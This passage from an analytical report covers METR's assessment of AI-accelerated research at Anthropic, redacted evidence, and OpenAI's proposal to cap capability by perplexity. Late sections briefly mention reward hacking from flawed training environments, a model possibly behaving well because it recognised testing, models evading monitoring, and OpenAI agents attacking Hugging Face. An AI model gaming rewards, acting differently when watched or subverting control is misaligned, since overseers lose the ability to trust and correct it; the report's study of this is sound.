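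This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that the public has a limited capacity for worry and directs it at the wrong thing. But the experiments took place in 2024 and used headlines about existential risk in general, so they do not show how people react to a company's warning about research automation. They also measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, research funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislative committee with one afternoon for witnesses, for example, has to choose whom to invite, even though a newspaper reader can worry about two dangers at once.

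## METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

A committee that called Anthropic as a witness in 2026 would have wanted to know whether the company had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic said in August that it had not yet done so, and in November that it had, on one reading of the threshold. In between, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal records. METR corrected Anthropic's public account, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence before publication.

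### A factor of 2

The threshold comes from Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version in force since July covers AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of leading researchers in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic's examples include AI, energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because it is easier to measure and because faster AI research could quickly lead to every other danger in the policy.

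There are two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company says its newest model does not seem close to doing. The other is for the pace of AI progress to show "dramatic acceleration", and the argument in 2026 was about this second way.

To find dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research. The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to hiring, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

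Doubling the rate of progress more than doubles the gain in a year, because progress in AI compounds. Anthropic gives the example of an ordinary year in which a developer uses 3 times as much computing power and finds methods that are 3 times as efficient, which makes a ninefold gain in what researchers call effective compute. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company that has doubled its rate makes that gain in one year.

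The factor of 2 applies to the pace at which models improve, not to how much work each researcher gets done. The two can differ because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish. The policy's February version described AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and readers noticed that the wording didn't make clear which was meant. Anthropic (2026) confirmed in April that it meant the pace of improvement.

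Anthropic's policy does not specify an index for measuring progress or how certain the company must be that the threshold has been met. Anthropic itself decides whether it has been met (the policy's wording is "if we determine"). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

### The February and August reports

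On 10 February, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

In its risk report of the same month, Anthropic considered several kinds of catastrophe. It judged that there was a "very low" risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing one by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

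METR thought a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions, and Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a no. METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work itself, which might also be dangerous.

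METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research. Outsiders could therefore reach a conclusion about full automation even though they found the company's own case weak. That approach works less well for judging how much a model speeds up research. The public would probably hear if a model replaced a field's scientists, but it can't see when a company's experiments start finishing sooner.

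The February report also relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes this but does not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold the material.

By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against their makers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company also reported signs that its models' ability to do automated research was accelerating. It had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared stronger than the best model it sold, and it did not plan to release Model 2.

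The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

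Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but few readers would have guessed the number was so close to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also said that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold by that date. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

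### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), computing power, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data.

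METR called the access Anthropic offered "unprecedented". It included measurements from different stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's description, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic could still decline individual requests.

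METR did not use the unreleased models itself. It says Anthropic offered data, analyses and interviews, and Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the models. The scores for those models were therefore Anthropic's own. METR could question the people who produced the scores but could not rerun the tests.

The records also contained dates that outsiders normally never see. METR could place an unreleased Anthropic model on the same timeline as the public models by using the day most employees got access to it. Someone who watches only product launches would miss the months when employees were already using a stronger model.

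### The estimate and its range

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR found that AECI scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but the real uncertainty is wider because, as Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how widely tasks vary in difficulty, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

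METR also tried including models from all developers, which lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is not real.

Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced Mythos, its most capable line of models. One unusually successful training run might explain a single jump, but a lasting change in the rate of improvement suggests that something is continuing to speed up the work. Mowshowitz argues that someone could defend the single-jump explanation using only the public models, but that the internal models' scores rule it out.

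Outsiders could do a little checking with the graph METR published. LessWrong forum user dprkay (2026) redrew it several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, with help from a Claude model. The user accepted that METR had ruled out a jump alone, but found that a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well.

| Estimate | How much faster than before |
|---|---|
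| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's rate after a one-off jump | 1.63 times |
| METR's calculation from Anthropic's private August figures | 1.97 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though about 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

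The overall judgement drew on other evidence as well as the index, and most but not all of the METR team agreed with it. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can say clearly what counts as a correct result. A model can get much better at these without improving as much at deciding which experiment is worth running.

METR also used a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy. It compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic made without much help from AI. Anthropic's progress may have been relatively slow for a time before late 2025, in which case a comparison with its fastest period would give a lower estimate of acceleration. But if AI was already helping noticeably by 2025, METR's baseline includes some of that acceleration, and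 the correct estimate would be higher.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A doubling caused by hiring would not meet the threshold, so METR also had to judge the cause. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. This is enough under the policy, which requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

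METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI's help they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. In its August report, Anthropic had taken a position close to METR's. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, but believed its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going.

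Anthropic staff gave a much larger number for their own work. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The average in Anthropic's March survey had been about 4. METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence.

A twelvefold gain for each researcher may be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study or see the unredacted report. She points out that models improve through both better methods and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve much more than twice as fast to double the overall rate.

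In the example in Anthropic's policy, doubled progress means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still grows threefold, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years' worth of improvement (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as usual, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

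Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. Cotra assumes a simple relationship, common in economics, in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power)

If computing power stays the same, labour must increase fourfold to double progress in methods and ninefold to triple it. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra arrives at perhaps a tenfold increase in labour, surprisingly close to what the staff reported.

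The match is suggestive, but it doesn't confirm either number. A different assumption about how much computing power matters would change Cotra's answer substantially. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, tried to estimate the same quantity from Anthropic's published figure for how much more code its engineers were adding, and noted that others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. One difficulty is that extra code may not be useful. If engineers can try many more ideas but find good ones no more often, the amount of code will rise much faster than progress.

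### Anthropic decides that it has met the threshold

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to file a prospectus describing its business and risks. Zinner compared three versions of the passage on research acceleration. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had happened in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. METR's two documents came out on 5 November. On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

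The day before, in its report on the abilities and risks of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements don't conflict, since the first judges only Mythos 5.2, while the second rests on the progress Anthropic expects from later models.

A good reason to let expectations count is that by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the company has already done the research that caused it, and any precaution will come late. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that much of its evidence was "derived from lagging indicators". But outsiders can't examine an expectation the way METR examined past scores. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR also could not share forecasts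 for future models with its readers.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader interested in safety would have had to look in a document written for investors. This made the statement somewhat more credible, since investors can sue a company over false claims in a prospectus. But it would be hard to prove in court that a company had not expected what it said it expected.

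Reasonable estimates ranged from 1.1 to 3, so a threshold of 2 could not by itself settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra compared METR's public report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant METR and Anthropic researchers doubted that it had done so by mid-July. In November, Anthropic decided, based on what it expected, that it had crossed the threshold, but left open whether its current models were enough. These judgments rely on much the same evidence but differ on the date, what counts as crossing, and how sure someone needs to be.

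Jasanoff found that regulators make a policy choice when they decide how much proof to demand about a chemical. Deciding how much proof to demand before declaring the research acceleration threshold met is also a policy choice. Someone who sees the threshold as an early warning would declare it met at a moderate probability, while someone who sees it as a finding of fact would wait for better data. Anthropic's policy leaves that choice to Anthropic, so METR recommended an interpretation but could not declare the threshold met.

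Anthropic also partly decides the practical consequences. Its policy calls for comprehensive logs of critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also calls for ambitious security projects, systematic checks on the models' behaviour and reports on the results. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

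If a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has redacted the report so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions, the policy requires a full external review. The reviewer would receive a version with almost nothing removed. It isn't clear that this rule has taken effect, because it applies to individual models, and Anthropic has said that the company has met the threshold without naming any model that has. In the prospectus, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications".

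### What Anthropic removed

METR opened its November assessment by explaining that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

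Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was responsible for most of the continuing acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, it also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. The public therefore saw the 80% figure and the conclusion that nothing obvious would stop the acceleration, but little of the support for either.

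People relied on these conclusions anyway. Within a week, Tom Davidson revised two forecasts in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now expected AI to fully automate AI research much sooner than before, and thought it moderately more likely that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. He argued that a doubling from extra research labour ruled out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power would hold progress back, though a shortage might still appear later. He also counted METR's claim of no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against the possibility that important new methods emerge only as training runs get larger. He took this claim on trust because the analysis behind it was redacted.

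This is very close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by authority. Readers accepted METR's conclusion because they believed METR had good reasons and could have explained them if Anthropic had allowed it. METR was uncomfortable with this, and wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to keep its confidential information from helping competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a post on X that the Associated Press reported and Brinsa quotes. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go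 faster. McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and so is one of the two people who make the company's final decisions about its risk assessments.

Secrecy may be justified if the danger is that AI research will go too fast, because publishing a detailed account of what speeds it up could add to the danger. A car maker in the 1960s could not plausibly have claimed that releasing its crash-test files would cause more crashes. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and a reader cannot tell whether a given redaction serves safety or the business.

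### How far to trust the result

METR changed what the public knew. It had found Anthropic's February argument inadequate, and in November it showed that the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" had concealed a figure of 1.97. Anthropic allowed both criticisms to be published. Four days after METR finished its work, Anthropic admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration. Five days after METR published, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced both, but Anthropic had its own data and might have reached the same position on its own.

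There are also good reasons to believe METR's estimate. METR took no payment and kept control of its methods and conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking to confirm an existing belief. A group that wanted to please Anthropic would also have been very unlikely to publish the 1.97 figure.

Other statisticians could reanalyse the published scores, as dprkay did, but they still could not repeat METR's assessment, because they cannot examine the evidence METR found most persuasive. If METR misread that evidence, or if Anthropic declined a request that would have changed the assessment, nobody outside the two organisations could tell.

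Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 in its report on an earlier model, and that adding the latest internal models raised it to about 1.9. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. Inside access was more useful for showing that the change was not just a single jump, and for judging how much of it came from AI. That second judgement is needed to distinguish research automation from an ordinary good year, and it depends most heavily on records that Anthropic controls.

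Publishing more of the evidence might not have settled the argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. More readers would have produced more interpretations, some of them possibly better than METR's.

Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but suggested that Congress demand the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Committee members could then read the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors, which answers much of McCandlish's objection. They would still need someone to explain it, and the people who know it best work for Anthropic or METR.

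## OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, less than a month after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. The limits would set how far beyond human ability AI may go. They could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

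Altman and Brockman suggested basing the agreement's limits on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which they called OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They thought the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that didn't.

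Police enforce speed limits with their own radar guns, and a driver who disputes a reading can ask for the gun's calibration record. If perplexity were measured the way OpenAI has measured it so far, only the company being regulated would be able to check whether its model was within the limit.

### How a model gets its score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words and look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". You do the same for every other token in the test text, take the negative logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

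log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the logarithms are base 2, perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the log-perplexity.

Suppose a model gives four words in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Base-2 logarithms measure surprise in bits, with one bit for a probability of 1/2 and two bits for 1/4. The four words therefore cost 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 bits, or 1.5 bits each on average, and the perplexity is 2^1.5, about 2.8. The model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely words. A model that predicted every word with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. (OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, which turn the 1.5 into about 1.04 but leave the perplexity the same.)

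Developers usually call log-perplexity "pretraining loss" because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for solving problems, writing code that works and being a helpful assistant. Log-perplexity doesn't reflect what the model learns in that stage.

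Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for perplexity as a measure eight days before Altman and Brockman did. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. If that is right, limiting how well a model predicts would limit its intelligence at the source. Perplexity also has practical advantages, since it condenses broad ability into one number, doesn't max out the way ordinary benchmarks do, and is something developers can measure before reinforcement learning starts.

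### Thirteen models and a bend in the line

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, and acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model was at 0.732. These scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token about a 37% chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

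METR published an analysis within two days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of the released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki said that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that people should expect more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the rate METR calculated, OpenAI's unreleased model would be about two and a half months from 0.70 and four months from 0.68. Anyone can now make this calculation, which only OpenAI could have made before 22 November.

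The meaning of the sum is less certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. It would therefore be unclear what a limit of 0.70 was preventing. Text is also inherently unpredictable to some degree, so the score must have a floor, and nobody knows where it is. Pachocki listed this among the weaknesses of the idea.

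The bend in the line could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord raised this possibility. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data. One of Ord's concerns was that the test text is computer code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so they might have improved at predicting code much faster than at predicting anything else.

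### Why outsiders can't repeat the measurement

The test code comes from OpenAI's private codebase, for the good reason that a model could score well on public text by remembering it from training. But outsiders can't see how difficult the code is, how much it resembles the code in recent training data, or whether some of it got into training after all. They usually can't get the right version of the model either, because the score is measured on the raw model and customers buy models that have already been through reinforcement learning.

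Two companies' perplexity scores are not comparable, even if both report them honestly, because their systems may split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's system treats "chocolate" as a single token and its model gives that token a probability of 1/4. The loss is 2 bits for one token, so the perplexity is 4. Another company's system splits the word into "choco" and "late", and its model gives each part a probability of 1/2. The loss for the whole word is still 2 bits, but the average is 1 bit per token, so the perplexity is 2. The second model looks much better, although both predicted the word equally well. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's own record may not correct for a change in how text is split between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

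When Anthropic published its scores on 4 December, its strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic's curve also steepens. Its loss fell by roughly 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025, and by roughly 0.043 a year between April and November 2026 if the newest unreleased model is included. This rough comparison of end points gives an acceleration of between two and three times, well below OpenAI's seven. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's pretraining really sped up more or whether its test exaggerates the change.

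Perplexity itself is not the source of these problems. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that measures how well models predict text from 546 domains of English and code, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for all the leading companies. Keeping the text secret until the day of the test would also address the problem of memorised answers. The companies would still have to let the third party test their raw models, including unannounced ones.

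Outsiders can already measure the perplexity of models whose weights are public. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did so for 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI down. He used text from after the models had finished training and corrected for differences in how they split text into tokens. He then modelled each finished model's score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index as depending on its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining therefore supplied about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%), and a cap on perplexity would not have limited that half.

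Ivanov also found that the type of test text, such as code or web pages, made little difference, which is some evidence against Ord's worry. The result may not carry over to OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would also put more effort into everything else, so the true slowdown might be smaller. But Ivanov published the analysis code, so readers can recalculate the 52%, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can recalculate the 0.761.

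### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, gave the company's answer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, sets out the argument with its figures.

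Kaplan's simplest objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic had scored OpenAI's models on its own version of the Epoch index, so Kaplan could compare those scores with the losses OpenAI had just published.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
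| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical perplexity, but o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning, which taught them to reason at length before answering. A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet in Anthropic's records all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

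This objection needed very little inside knowledge. Mowshowitz had made much the same point four days earlier using only OpenAI's graph, which shows similar scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 even though the models are almost three years apart. Outsiders can criticise a company's published figures about as well as a rival can.

Kaplan's next objection was that companies could make their models' losses look worse than they are. For example, they could change how training winds down, or train the model partly on some goal other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a bad score would lose a company almost no business. A company could look worse on an index of the finished model's abilities only by selling a worse product or lying.

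Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give Z a probability of zero, and since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. Anybody would notice that trick, but to find subtler ones, auditors would have to read the company's training methods and data, and might need to train the model a little further to see what it could really do. They might also disagree about what counts as cheating, because a company could have an honest reason to change its tokens or its training goal. Enforcing a perplexity limit would therefore require people with deep access to the company as well as a published number.

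The remaining objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with rewards, and a mistake in even one can teach a model to earn rewards in ways nobody intended. Kaplan reported that flawed environments had contributed to some recent incidents. He also gave scores from automated audits of four Claude models that went through reinforcement learning at around the same time, where a lower score means less misbehaviour. The models with stronger pretraining scored lower, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

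Kaplan accepted that four models from one company are weak evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well for that reason. OpenAI, on the other hand, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Outsiders can contribute little to this part of the dispute without seeing the environments and audits, and comparing models that differ only in how much of each kind of training they received.

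Kaplan suggested keeping loss as an early warning and adding an index of finished abilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved. Evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and the waiting period Amodei proposed would give them time. This combination would be harder to game than perplexity alone, but it would require more things that only a developer can supply. The index in Kaplan's article was Anthropic's own version, and Anthropic ran Claude with its best internal settings but OpenAI's models with the settings the public gets, so its scores are not a fair basis for judging which company is ahead.

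Outsiders can estimate for themselves how much computing power is used to train a model, because chips and power stations are hard to hide. On the day of Kaplan's article, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that people tend to overestimate this amount. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. Kaplan thought that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single training run, because better methods now account for most of the progress. If so, outsiders have learned from Anthropic that the measure they can most easily estimate has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

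### Measuring automated research from outside

Perplexity shows that models are improving, but not whether AI is improving them. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of development work done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring these systems, deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 metrics covering how much AI R&D is done by AI, how this affects the pace of progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. The paper recommends that companies and independent groups start tracking them, with government support, but it identifies only two that third parties could feasibly estimate from public sources.

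The number is so small because companies hold most of the data. One metric is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than to staff. This share should rise if AI is replacing researchers. A company's finance department has the figures, and an analyst might make a rough estimate from the accounts that publicly traded companies must publish. Another metric is how researchers divide their time, for example between writing code and checking what AI has written. Outsiders could ask them, but only the employer can compare their answers with records of the work. The paper also proposes counting incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. A company's logs show these incidents if its monitoring catches them. The public hears about one when the company reports it or when it harms someone outside the company, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging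 Face.

Experiments can fill part of the gap. In 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models are long out of date, but the method is still sound, and METR didn't need an AI developer's permission to use it. However, it measures how AI affects programmers in general, and researchers at a leading AI company may have better models and do very different work.

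### Public signs of acceleration

Outsiders have had more success in detecting that progress has sped up. METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task that it completes half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers who devised the measure, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. It noted that the pace might have increased in 2024, but it had only six data points. By early 2026 it had enough data to be more confident, and *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. In November 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at 3.6 months.

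Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for the same change in four measures, and most showed progress speeding up around the time reasoning models such as o1 arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, where a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suspects that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. Part of the gain on the other measures may therefore come from companies training on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

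Even so, METR and Epoch found acceleration using models that anyone can pay to use, which is evidence against the claim that only developers can see it. METR says that several developers have given it access and free use of their models, but a funder could pay for that use instead.

The public measures provide much weaker evidence about what caused the acceleration. Epoch points out that, within the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, let models spend more computing power on each answer, and had them write out their reasoning. Each of these changes could make models improve faster even if people did all the research. The halving of METR's doubling time is also a different change from the one in its later finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The time-horizon trend sped up in 2024, so most of that faster period falls inside the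 baseline from which METR measured Anthropic's acceleration. To attribute the later change largely to AI, METR needed Anthropic's records and staff.

Public measures also arrive late, because they cover only models that the public can use. According to the figures Kaplan published, Anthropic had an internal model in September 2026 that scored 181.8 on its index, and another in November that scored 186.3. Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, scored 179.4. Even with perfect tests, an outsider who tested Fable 5.2 in November would have measured a weaker model than the one Anthropic had in September. Under METR's 3.6-month doubling time, time horizons grow by nearly half in two months. The delay would matter less if developers released every model promptly, but the faster AI research goes, the more a developer gains by keeping its best model for its own researchers.

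## Biological weapons: trials run outside the companies

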